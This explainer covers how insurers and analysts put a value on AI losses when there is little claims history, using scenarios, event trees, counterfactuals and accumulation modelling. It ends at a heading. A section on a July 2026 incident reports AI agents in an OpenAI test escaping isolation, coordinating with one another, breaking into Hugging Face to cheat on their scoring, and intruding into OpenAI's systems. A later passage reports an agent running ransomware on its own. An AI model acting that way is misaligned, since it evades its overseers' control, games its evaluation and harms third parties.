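# Valuing long-term AI risks with scenarios when there is little loss data

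## What it means to value a risk that has no loss record

Valuing a risk means putting a money figure on losses that might happen. Insurers use the figure to set premiums, insurers and banks use it to decide how much capital to hold, and regulators use it to judge whether a firm could survive a bad year. For car accidents and house fires, actuaries, the specialists who calculate the figure, use decades of past claims. There is no such history for losses from artificial intelligence (AI). Most businesses started using the current generation of AI systems, which run on large language models, only after 2022. Insurers worry most about a failure at one model provider that harms thousands of its customers at once, and their claims files contain no example of such a loss.

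Without a loss record, people who need a figure build it from scenarios. A scenario is a chain of events that ends in a loss, described in enough detail to estimate the loss. For example, an update might make a widely used model misread invoices, so that its customers pay the wrong suppliers for two days. An analyst estimates how large the loss would be and how likely it is, then uses the two estimates to calculate a price, a capital requirement or a stress-test result. Both estimates replace figures that an insurer would normally take from past claims.

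### How insurers value a risk from past claims

Suppose an insurer covers a fleet of 10,000 delivery vans and pays 5,000 claims totaling $20 million over ten years. It pays an average of 500 claims a year at $4,000 each, which comes to $2 million a year, or $200 per van each year. The insurer has to charge more than $200 because it has expenses and some years will be worse than average.

To estimate how bad a year could get, the actuary fits one probability distribution to the yearly number of claims and another to the cost of each claim. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of claims, drawing a cost for each and adding up the costs. After 10,000 simulated years, the actuary ranks them by total loss. The tail figures below are illustrative.

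| Measure | Definition | The van fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often a kind of loss event is expected, usually per year | 500 claims a year |
| Severity | The size of the loss if the event happens | $4,000 a claim, on average |
| Expected loss | The average loss per year: frequency times average severity | 500 × $4,000 = $2 million |
| Exceedance curve | For each size of loss, the yearly chance of losing at least that much | One point on it: a 1-in-10 chance of losing $2.2 million or more |
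| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss exceeded with no more than a stated chance | 50 of the 10,000 years cost more than $2.4 million, so the 1-in-200 VaR is $2.4 million |
| Tail value at risk (TVaR) | The average loss in the worst stated share of outcomes | Those 50 years cost $2.5 million on average |

The van fleet is an easy case because its many small, unrelated accidents average out, and even a very bad year costs only a quarter more than a normal one. A single event that would cost $500 million and has a 1-in-250 chance of happening in any year also has an expected loss of $2 million. Yet its 1-in-200 VaR is zero, because only about 40 of 10,000 simulated years contain a loss. Its TVaR is $400 million, the average of the worst 50 years, of which 40 cost $500 million and 10 cost nothing. An insurer that looked only at expected loss would treat the two risks as equal, and one that looked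 only at VaR would hold no capital against the $500 million event.

### What an empty record proves

A risk of that second type usually leaves no claims to study, but the absence of claims still limits how high the rate of events could plausibly be. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Statisticians set the 95% upper limit on the rate at the λ for which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/T events a year.

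With no losses in five years, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is 3/5, or 0.6 a year, which is one loss every 20 months. An insurer with this record can rule out an average of one loss a year, since five years would pass without a loss less than 1% of the time at that rate, but it can rule out little else. A 1-in-200-year event would be absent from a five-year record 97.5% of the time, and ruling out any rate above 1 in 200 a year would take about 600 loss-free years.

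The record also does little to help an analyst choose between two low rates. An analyst who starts out thinking annual rates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 are equally likely should, after five years without a loss, put the odds at about 52 to 48 in favour of the lower rate. For a $500 million loss, the expected annual loss is $10 million at the higher rate and $2.5 million at the lower.

Insurers normally make up for a shortage of years by pooling data from many firms. If 120 firms each go five years without a loss, the insurer has 600 firm-years of data, enough to put each firm's annual loss rate below 1 in 200. This works only if the firms' losses are independent.

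### Why AI loss data are scarce

An insurer knows what a claim cost only after closing it, and few AI claims have closed. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 insurance products, policy add-ons and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. None of the products that expressly cover AI losses had a published loss development triangle, the standard table of how each year's claims grow until they settle. Two specialist sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been writing such cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but does not publish its losses on that cover. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that closed claim histories "do not yet exist" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little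 human supervision.

Insurers have probably recorded some AI losses under other names. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 lay in older policies, such as cyber and general liability, that neither name AI nor exclude it. (The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI cover.) When a claims handler files an AI loss as a professional error, an actuary searching for AI claims will not find it. Lawsuits do not make up for the missing data, because many are settled out of court, often months or years after the event.

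The little experience insurers have with AI goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that building a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 10 years for cars. If only the last eight months of experience describe the systems now in use, an insurer with no recorded losses can put an upper limit of 4.5 losses a year on the rate, compared with 0.6 if five years of experience counted. That is the most pessimistic assumption, since some kinds of failure persist from one generation of models to the next. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results. The errors are similar, but the solar company put its lost contracts at tens of millions of dollars, so the older case is a poor guide to the size of losses.

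Reporting is also incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public, and public databases rely heavily on press reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that those companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. Firms also miss some of their own failures, because an agent can keep running normally while it produces plausible wrong answers. Missing reports weaken the empty-record calculation. If only one loss in ten becomes known, five years with no known losses cap the true rate at 6 losses a year.

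Model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world comes to differ from its training data, may be a risk with no loss record. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026 that contains no case of drift, although seven products in their review are sold as covering it. It seems more likely that journalists do not notice a slow decline than that drift has caused no losses.

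Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Sharing models creates accumulation risk, the risk that one cause hits many insured firms at once, and it undoes the pooling described above. If 120 firms all depend on one model, five years without a loss give the insurer five years of evidence about that model rather than 600 firm-years. Selling more policies increases the possible loss but adds almost nothing to what the insurer knows about how often losses occur.

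### What data exist in late 2026

Incident counts are the most plentiful data. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025; *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, describes them as severe underestimates. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, over two thirds of them from an OECD monitor that groups news reports. They coded each incident for the type of harm, who suffered it and who provided or used the system, but not for what it cost.

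The trend in these counts is hard to interpret. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found yearly growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% across four databases of incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warned against treating the numbers as actuarial loss estimates because wider adoption and changes in reporting also push them up. To estimate frequency, Trout and colleagues tried to compare incidents with usage. Their incident index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while their usage index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The indices also combine very different harms, so a fall in the ratio could hide a rise in the few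 that are expensive.

Lawsuits are closer to insured losses than incidents are, but the counts disagree. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites more than 700 US suits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, while Trout and colleagues give some 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The two cannot be counting the same thing, and neither gives the amounts paid. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) also found that misinformation dominates the incidents while intellectual property dominates the litigation. An actuary who weighted future claims by incident counts would therefore give too much weight to misinformation and too little to intellectual property.

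Claims data are scarce. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes an analysis by Coalition, a cyber insurer, of nearly 200 claims from 2023 to 2025. Chatbots were involved in 5% of the web-privacy claims, which means ten claims at most. A few large losses are public, including a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million in 2024 and a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic, an AI developer, is reportedly paying partly out of its own funds, according to EconoFact. Such cases help an analyst gauge severity, but they became known because they were large, so an analyst can't use them to estimate the typical loss or how often losses occur.

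Some researchers use simulated claims when real ones are missing. Xu and colleagues built a portfolio of 25,000 artificial episodes and found that pricing each from a log of the agent's actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. They measured the error against losses that their own rules had assigned, so the improvement shows that the pricing closely follows the assumptions in those rules. Real claims are needed to test whether the assumptions match actual losses.

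### Known odds, unknown odds and events nobody has thought of

The American economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, from *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), fits this shortage of data well. He used "risk" for cases with known odds, such as the roll of a die or the share of similar houses that burn down in a year. He used "uncertainty" for cases where a person can name the event but has no similar cases from which to estimate its odds. Neither term covers events that nobody has thought of.

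AI losses fall into all of these states. A company whose chatbot handles a million conversations a year can check a sample and learn its error rate fairly well. The failure of a major model provider is a known possibility, but there is no record of such failures from which to estimate its odds. Judgments about AI as a whole hide this difference. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 finding by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Leung and colleagues assessed each peril separately and judged invented answers from chatbots insurable on all six of their criteria, partly because several insurers already quote a price. But a quoted price is weak evidence that the odds are known when no seller has published its losses.

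Later probability theorists, including Leonard Savage, objected to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argued that anyone who has to act can be treated as holding a probability, which their choices reveal. For example, an underwriter who sells $100 million of cover for $1 million and expects at least to break even is acting as if the chance of a total loss were no more than 1 in 100. But Knight's distinction still matters in practice. If one competent underwriter puts the chance of a provider failure at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in 5,000, neither will live to see enough loss data to show who is right, and the price will depend on which of them the insurer asks.

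A list of scenarios cannot include events nobody has thought of. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, insurers faced cyber losses under property policies whose drafters had never considered a cyber attack. Security specialists had known about destructive malware for years, so what counts as unimagined depends on who is doing the valuing. Asking more people leaves fewer surprises, but it never shows that the list of scenarios is complete. An insurer can limit its loss from causes nobody named by capping its payment on each policy, although the caps on thousands of policies can still add up to a very large sum.

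### Forecasts, scenarios, stress tests and valuations

Four kinds of statement about future losses look alike in writing. One is the scenario, which describes an event without giving its probability. A scenario for a three-day outage at a large model provider, for example, would describe the outage from its cause to the customers who cannot trade. Underwriters and risk managers use scenarios to find out which of their policies or operations an event would affect.

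"There is a 4% chance of such an outage next year" is a forecast. Planners use forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and forecasts can later be scored against what happened. A stress test estimates what a given adverse scenario would do to a firm or a financial system. It might find, for example, that an insurer would pay $300 million after the outage and still meet its capital requirement. Boards and supervisors can use that result to judge resilience without knowing how likely the outage is. A valuation combines the loss with its probability. Multiplying $300 million by 4% gives an expected loss of $12 million a year, which is the starting point for an underwriter's premium or for an AI developer's decision to buy cover or set money aside.

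Readers go wrong when they mistake a scenario for a forecast. Trout and colleagues write that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of US output if it set off an economic slowdown. That is a scenario with a severity but no probability, and it becomes a forecast only when someone adds one. If the chance were 1 in 100 a year, the expected direct damage would be $1 billion a year, but at 1 in 10,000 it would be only $10 million.

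## How the scenarios are built

Analysts have to describe the event that causes a loss before they can estimate how large or how likely the loss is. *Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (Strong, Carpenter and Ralph, 2020), a guide from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, sets out eight steps for building and using a scenario. In the first five, analysts choose a risk, research it, decide what the scenario is for, sketch several candidates and expand the best ones into full narratives. In the last three, they estimate the losses, report them and revise the scenario as conditions change.

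The guide mainly covers shocks, which are sudden events such as an outage, rather than trends, which build up slowly. A trend is harder to insure because nobody can say which day the loss began. Strong and colleagues write that trend risks, which would include model drift, are typically not insurable.

Strong and colleagues also distinguish plausible scenarios from probable ones. A scenario is plausible if readers find the argument for it credible, whatever its probability. Insurers need plausible accounts of improbable events, because those are the ones that could ruin them.

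### From an exposure to a finished scenario

The invoice-misreading update mentioned in the opening section is only the idea for a scenario. An analyst has to add a lot of detail before an underwriter can use it. The figures below are illustrative.

The analyst starts with the exposure, meaning the policies or operations that the event could hit. Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 mid-sized firms against payment errors, and 600 of them use AI agents that all run on the same model to read invoices and pay suppliers. At 200 of those 600 firms, no employee approves the payments. Strong and colleagues recommend assessing the hazard (what could go wrong), the exposure and the vulnerability (how easily the hazard would do damage) separately. Here the hazard is a faulty model, the exposure is the 600 firms, and the 200 without human approval are the most vulnerable. An analyst who does not know where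 to start can work backwards from a loss that would ruin the insurer, as in a reverse stress test.

The next step is to specify the trigger, the event that starts the chain. For example, the provider releases an update on the last Monday of the month, when firms pay most of their suppliers, and the new version misreads account numbers on a common invoice layout. This is more useful than "the model fails", which could mean an outage, a wrong answer or a data leak, and each of those could fall under a different policy.

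The causal path connects the trigger to the loss. In this scenario, the agent pays the right amounts into the wrong accounts. The firms' accounting software compares amounts but not account numbers, so it does not flag the payments. After two days, unpaid suppliers complain, the provider withdraws the update, and the firms try to get their money back, but some recipients have already spent it. The analyst needs a reason for every link, because one working safeguard, such as software that also compared account numbers, would stop the loss.

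The footprint is everything the event reaches, in this case the 200 firms without human approval. The analyst also has to set more than one duration. The wrong payments last two days, but recovering the money might take three weeks, and a business interruption policy could pay for the longer period.

The analyst then writes milder and harsher variants, changing only one or two assumptions at a time so that it is easier to see which ones matter. In the table below, a firm-day is one day on which one firm sends all its payments to the wrong accounts.

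| Variant | Firms affected | Working days until the provider withdraws the update | Share of payments that go astray | Firm-days of wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 200 | 0.5 | All | 100 |
| Original | 200 | 2 | All | 400 |
| Wider | 450 | 2 | All | 900 |
| Slower | 200 | 30 | 1 in 50 | 120 |

The slower variant misdirects less than a third as many payments as the original, although it sounds the most alarming because nobody notices the fault for six weeks. Each misdirected payment could still cost more, because old payments are harder to recover. Analysts who skip this arithmetic can easily focus on the wrong variant.

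Finally, the analyst records every assumption with its source and date. The figure of 600 firms might come from a questionnaire that customers filled in last spring, while the claim about accounting software might rest on a conversation with one customer. Recording both sources lets readers see that the second assumption is much weaker. Strong and colleagues want analysts to tell readers how far they can rely on the results and to update scenarios as conditions change. AI agents go through a development cycle in about eight months, so a two-year-old scenario may describe software that no customer still uses.

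### Breaking a failure into an event tree

These steps start from an event, and one way to find events is to draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches wherever something could stop it. For the invoice scenario, suppose the provider produces two faulty updates a year and its testing misses 1 in 10. When one gets through, the provider fails to withdraw it within a few hours 1 time in 5, and the customers' own checks then miss the errors 1 time in 4.

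| How the fault ends | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing catches it | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The provider withdraws the update within hours | 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Customers' checks catch the errors | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.03 |
| The wrong payments go through for days | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.01 |

The last row is the original scenario, which happens about once a century on these figures. The tree also shows an event that the analyst might have overlooked, in which the provider withdraws a faulty update within hours, but after some wrong payments have gone out. This event costs less each time but happens about once every six years, 16 times as often as the original scenario.

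The multiplication is only right if each probability takes account of the failures before it. If the customers' checks run on the same model as the agent and misread the same account numbers, the chance that they miss the errors is close to 1 rather than 1 in 4. The frequency of the worst outcome then rises from 0.01 to about 0.04 a year. Engineers used event trees in nuclear safety, where they had failure records for many pumps and valves. Analysts have no comparable records for the safeguards around AI models, so an event tree for an AI failure is more useful for identifying events than for estimating their frequency.

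### Combining the values of key variables

An event tree starts from a fault someone has already identified. An analyst can search more widely by listing the main ways AI failures differ and combining them systematically. Strong and colleagues recommend summarising each candidate scenario by its key variables and choosing candidates that contrast.

For example, an analyst might use four variables:

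- what goes wrong: an outage, wrong output, a data leak or a harmful action by an agent
- where the fault starts: at one customer, at the model provider or at the company that hosts the model
- how long it lasts: hours, days or weeks
- whether anyone notices at once: yes or no

These values give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Nine of them are outages that nobody notices, which make little sense, so 63 remain. The analyst would sketch a few that differ sharply, then develop the most useful ones.

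This method is useful because it produces combinations nobody would have thought to write down. One of the 63 is an agent that takes harmful actions inside a model provider for weeks before anyone notices. Many underwriters would probably have rejected that scenario at the start of 2026, but something close to it happened that summer at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

The method has two weaknesses. The grid contains only the variables and values that somebody put into it, and it grows quickly. Adding industry as a variable with five values would turn 63 combinations into 315. That is far more than an insurer could study in detail, so the analyst still has to use judgment to choose among them.

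### Asking how a near miss could have gone worse

Another way to find events is to start with one that happened. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2021) treats the past as one of many outcomes that chance could have produced, whereas actuaries normally treat it as fixed. Gordon Woo is a catastrophe specialist at RMS, a company that models risks for insurers. He recommends looking for downward counterfactuals, which are versions of a past event that turned out worse. Psychologists already used the term, and *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* traces its use in risk analysis to a 2016 paper by Woo.

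The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 can be turned into a worse scenario by changing only its date. It spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. RMS's *Reimagining History* (2017) puts the possible global loss at about ten times the actual one if the attack had come before the patch. Lloyd's *What if* describes an airliner that nearly caused the worst disaster in aviation history at San Francisco in July 2017, which was avoided because the pilot pulled up at the last second. An insurer that looked only at its claims would have learned almost nothing from this near miss.

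People tend to judge a past event by how it ended, which psychologists call outcome bias. When an event ends well, few people ask how it could have ended badly. Insurance News discusses a 2014 fire that spread through flammable cladding on a Melbourne apartment block, and whether a downward counterfactual of that fire could have helped prevent the Grenfell Tower fire in London three years later. The connection is reasonable, but the writer already knew about Grenfell. An analyst in 2014 would have had hundreds of other near misses to consider, and most of those have not been followed by a disaster.

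### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI near miss so far took place in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download.

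Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

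The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. If Hugging Face had claimed on a cyber policy, the insurer's records would probably show little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the breach.

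In a mild downward counterfactual, Hugging Face goes offline for several days. This requires no change in the agents' goals. A week before the attack, they had already knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services through heavy use. If the same had happened to Hugging Face, firms whose products load models from the site might have had to stop trading until it came back. An insurer could estimate its exposure by asking customers whether they depend on the site and how long they could manage without it.

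In the harsher version, the agents alter a popular public model and firms go on downloading it. Hugging Face looked for such tampering and did not find it. Each firm would have installed the altered model in its own systems, so one intrusion could have led to claims from hundreds of policyholders. The footprint would be the number of firms that downloaded the model before anyone noticed. An analyst might use two variants for the duration, one of a few days and one of almost eight weeks. The shorter reflects Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion within days. The longer reflects OpenAI, where agents had first got onto the internet without permission by 26 May. Security staff there looked into alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but only an investigation that began on 19 July revealed how far the agents had gone.

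Outsiders cannot tell how near this miss was, because they do not know whether the agents could have changed public files or why the attack faded. Philipp Dubach, a commentator, points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of altered software does not show that the agents lacked the access to alter it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so an analyst cannot assume that a safeguard would stop the next attack at the same point.

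The harsher version is less likely with these agents, because altering public models would not have improved their test scores. But OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and a criminal could use one for quite different aims. An insurer should therefore treat deliberate tampering as a separate scenario with a human attacker, and use the July incident as evidence that AI agents can carry out most of the steps.

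The public record also has gaps. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to about a week of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was outside their scope. An analyst who builds a scenario on the incident should list these gaps among the assumptions and revise the scenario if more information comes out.

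### Separating the writers from the underwriters

An insurer that writes its own scenarios has a reason to keep them mild, because severe ones make its business look riskier. One solution is to have someone else write them, as the US Treasury does for terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In a regular exercise called a data call, it sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack, including the date, the street corner and the boundaries of the affected area. Insurers report what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They all use the same simplifying assumptions, such as counting only medical costs in workers' claims, so their answers are easier to compare.

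The exact location matters because it lets an insurer look up every policy inside the boundary. An AI failure spreads through shared software rather than across an area, so an AI version of the data call would need to name the model and version that failed. Insurers could answer only if they knew which models their customers used.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning this exercise into a continuing process for AI. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a public body, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The underwriters also update their estimates for real events. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and repeats the process with a new scenario.

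The estimates are a form of expert elicitation, but the underwriters get far more detail than the one-line questions common on prediction markets provide. Each scenario describes who acts, what they do and how one event leads to the next. Carpenter and colleagues particularly value scenarios with a turning point at which a different action would have prevented the loss. In the invoice example, requiring an employee to approve any payment to a new account would be such an action. The insurer can make its customers adopt this rule even if the underwriters' estimates are poor.

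Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has. Their estimate of the expected loss from catastrophes covers the first two groups:

**Expected loss = λᴼ × ξᴼ + λᴵ × ξᴵ**

Here λ is the frequency and ξ is the average loss, with O for observed events and I for imagined ones. Suppose observed events happen 0.5 times a year and cost $20 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Imagined events happen 0.01 times a year and cost $2 billion each, which adds $20 million a year. The total is $30 million a year, and two thirds of it comes from imagined events.

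An analyst who writes no scenarios might still notice some of the imagined risk, for instance from reading the news. Carpenter and colleagues call this share π. If π is 0.3, the analyst counts $6 million of the $20 million and reports a total of $16 million. The error is (π − 1) × λᴵ × ξᴵ, or −0.7 × $20 million, a shortfall of $14 million.

### What the formula takes for granted

Carpenter and colleagues measure the $14 million shortfall against the scenario estimates themselves, so it doesn't prove that writing scenarios gives a better answer. The shortfall is the difference between two opinions, and it shows that one analyst's estimate is too low only if the other's is about right. They acknowledge that an imagined loss has "no reality check". To allow for mistakes, they add a random error to each estimated loss and assume that these errors average out to zero. On that assumption, mistakes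 make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down.

For the imagined part of the risk, the scenario team reports $20 million a year and the other analyst reports $6 million. The analyst's figure is more accurate if the true value is below $13 million, the midpoint between them. For a $2 billion loss, that means a true frequency below 0.0065 a year, or about 1 in 154. So if the scenario team overestimates the frequency by more than about 54%, its figure is less accurate than that of the analyst, who missed 70% of the risk. An error that large would not be unusual for events that have never happened.

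Estimates of a scenario's probability are likely to be biased. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, although every extra detail can only make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios rich in causal detail, so their process could encourage overestimates. But an underwriter who takes the invoice scenario literally, with that layout failing on that particular Monday, will make the opposite mistake and put its probability close to zero. The agency therefore has to say which wider class of events each scenario represents. In its data call, the Treasury asks mainly for losses. This largely avoids the problem, but it also means that the data call provides little evidence that underwriters can estimate frequencies.

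Overlapping scenarios also bias the estimate. If the agency describes the same $2 billion event twice with different details and counts it as two risks, the imagined part rises from $20 million to $40 million a year even though the danger has not changed. Carpenter and colleagues note that categories of events must not overlap if analysts add them up. Telling events apart is harder for AI than for terrorism, where two attacks in different cities are obviously separate, because a faulty update and a three-day outage may be two descriptions of one failure.

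Carpenter and colleagues consider how excessive anxiety about AI could distort estimates for what they call red line events, whose expected loss is high enough for a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. If the writers and the underwriters both exaggerate, the published estimate can wrongly reach that level. An analyst who ignored the scenario would have avoided the error. The danger is greatest in early rounds. An overestimate of $100 million a year in one round raises the average by $50 million after two rounds but by only $5 million after twenty, if no other round repeats it.

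Carpenter and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where only the writers are too anxious. Because the underwriters did not write the story, they can read it sceptically and give it a low frequency. If they cut the frequency of the $2 billion event from 0.01 to 0.0005 a year, its expected loss falls from $20 million to $1 million. This is the best argument for keeping the two groups apart, but it also assumes that underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the catastrophe gets larger. Carpenter and colleagues do not explain how underwriters would acquire this skill. Underwriters have the least experience with the largest events, so they could just as easily dismiss a real danger as correct an exaggerated one.

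The $30 million and $16 million figures both exclude events that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario removes one event from that group, but nobody can measure how much is left, and new AI systems keep adding to it. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writing scenarios could make an analyst overconfident about the remainder, whereas someone who has written none might assume it is very large. They recommend continuing as long as another round is worth more than it costs, but that value depends on events nobody has described yet. If new rounds stop producing new kinds of events, the list may be nearly complete or the writers may have run out of ideas. An agency could get some indication of which is true by giving the task to people who have not read the earlier scenarios.

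## Estimating how large the loss would be

An analyst estimates the loss from a finished scenario by multiplying the number of units exposed, the share of them that the event affects, and the average loss per affected unit. The terms of the insurance policies then determine how much of that loss the insurer pays.

In the invoice scenario, a faulty update makes AI agents send two days of supplier payments to the wrong accounts. The exposed units are the 600 firms whose agents run on the faulty model, and the update affects the third of them where no employee approves payments. Suppose each of those 200 firms fails to recover $200,000 and spends another $50,000 tracing payments and correcting its books. These figures and the policy terms below are illustrative.

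**Economic loss = 600 firms × 1/3 × $250,000 = $50 million**

Each firm's policy has a deductible of $50,000, which the firm pays itself, and a limit of $200,000, the most the insurer pays. If each of the 200 firms loses $250,000, the insurer pays $200,000 per firm, or $40 million in total. If half the firms lose $100,000 each and the other half lose $400,000 each, the insurer pays $50,000 per firm in the first group and $200,000 per firm in the second, or $25 million in total. The economic loss is $50 million in both cases, so an analyst who knows only the average loss per firm cannot work out what the insurer owes. If one policy in five in each group also excludes losses caused by AI, the insurer's payout in the second case falls to $20 million.

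Errors in the three factors multiply too. If each factor could be half or twice the analyst's figure, the true economic loss could be anywhere from $6 million to $400 million. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error would be a factor of about 3.3 rather than 8. They won't cancel if the analyst took all three figures from the same set of optimistic questionnaire answers.

The loss per firm is often the hardest factor to estimate because it depends on how well a firm can work without its AI system. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a classification by the insurer Allianz Commercial that includes "AI-dependency" losses, in which something other than AI causes a disruption and reliance on AI prolongs it. For example, a flood might close a data centre used by a firm that no longer employs anyone who can pay invoices by hand. An analyst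 who counts only losses that AI causes directly would leave out this loss.

### What the economy loses and what insurers pay

Working out the insured share means reading several kinds of policy, because one event can trigger some and not others. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, considers the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, so the victim of such an attack could probably claim for restoring its data and for lost business. A company whose AI agent goes rogue and carries out the attack is less well covered, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover damage to others and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company.

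General liability policies are changing faster than cyber policies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most US commercial insurers, now offers two exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for both physical injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other keeps the cover for physical injury. Artzt and deVadoss report in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large US insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. An exclusion reduces the insured loss but not the economic loss, which the policyholder or the victim then bears.

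How an attack unfolds can also change which part of an insurance policy pays. Artzt and deVadoss describe a ransomware attack, reported by the security firm Sysdig in July 2026, that an AI agent apparently carried out without human direction. The agent encrypted a production database and discarded the key. Paying a ransom could not have restored the data, so an analyst would have to replace the ransom in the loss estimate with the cost of rebuilding the database and the business lost in the meantime.

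### Why shared systems make the worst years worse

The invoice scenario affects 200 firms at once because they share a model. An insurer that assessed each firm separately could estimate every firm's risk correctly and still badly underestimate its own total losses in its worst year.

Suppose 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. In one version, their losses are independent. In the other, half of each firm's risk comes from a shared AI model that has a 1% chance of failing each year and causes losses at 500 of the firms when it does.

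| | Independent losses | Half the risk from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's chance of a loss | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Insurer's expected loss | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Insurer's 1-in-200 VaR | About $19 million | Just over $500 million |

Adding up the firms' expected losses gives the right total in both versions but doesn't measure the tail. Adding up their VaRs doesn't measure it either. If each firm has a 1% chance of loss, its 1-in-200 VaR is $1 million and the sum is $1 billion, which is far too high. If the chance is 0.4%, each VaR is zero and so is the sum. The insurer has to simulate the shared failure as a single event.

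Selling more policies does not remove this risk. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

**q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²**

where q is the chance of a shared failure, μ₁ is the average loss per policy in a year with one, and μ₀ is the average in a year without. In the example, q is 0.01 and the two averages differ by $500,000, so the standard deviation settles at about $50,000 per policy. With independent losses it would be about $3,100 for 1,000 policies and $315 for 100,000.

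Xu and colleagues also estimate what a shared failure might add to a large provider's liabilities. They assume 10 million customers, a 1% chance of failure and an average loss of $50,000 per customer, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion. If the failure happened, the total loss would be $500 billion.

Besides models, Allianz lists training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres as things that firms share. An insurer might limit itself to 600 customers on each of two rival models, then discover that 400 from each group use the same cloud service. A cloud outage would then hit 800 customers, more than the failure of either model would. Firms can also share the software that connects agents to their files and tools, even if they use different models and cloud services. In the Sysdig case, the agent got in by using a known flaw in a widely used tool and passwords that nobody had changed.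 An attacker could repeat this with little effort against every firm with the same weakness.

Insurers worry more about many claims arising at once than about a very expensive loss at one company. AI Central cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single firm. He was more concerned about a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

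### Borrowing a distribution from a similar process

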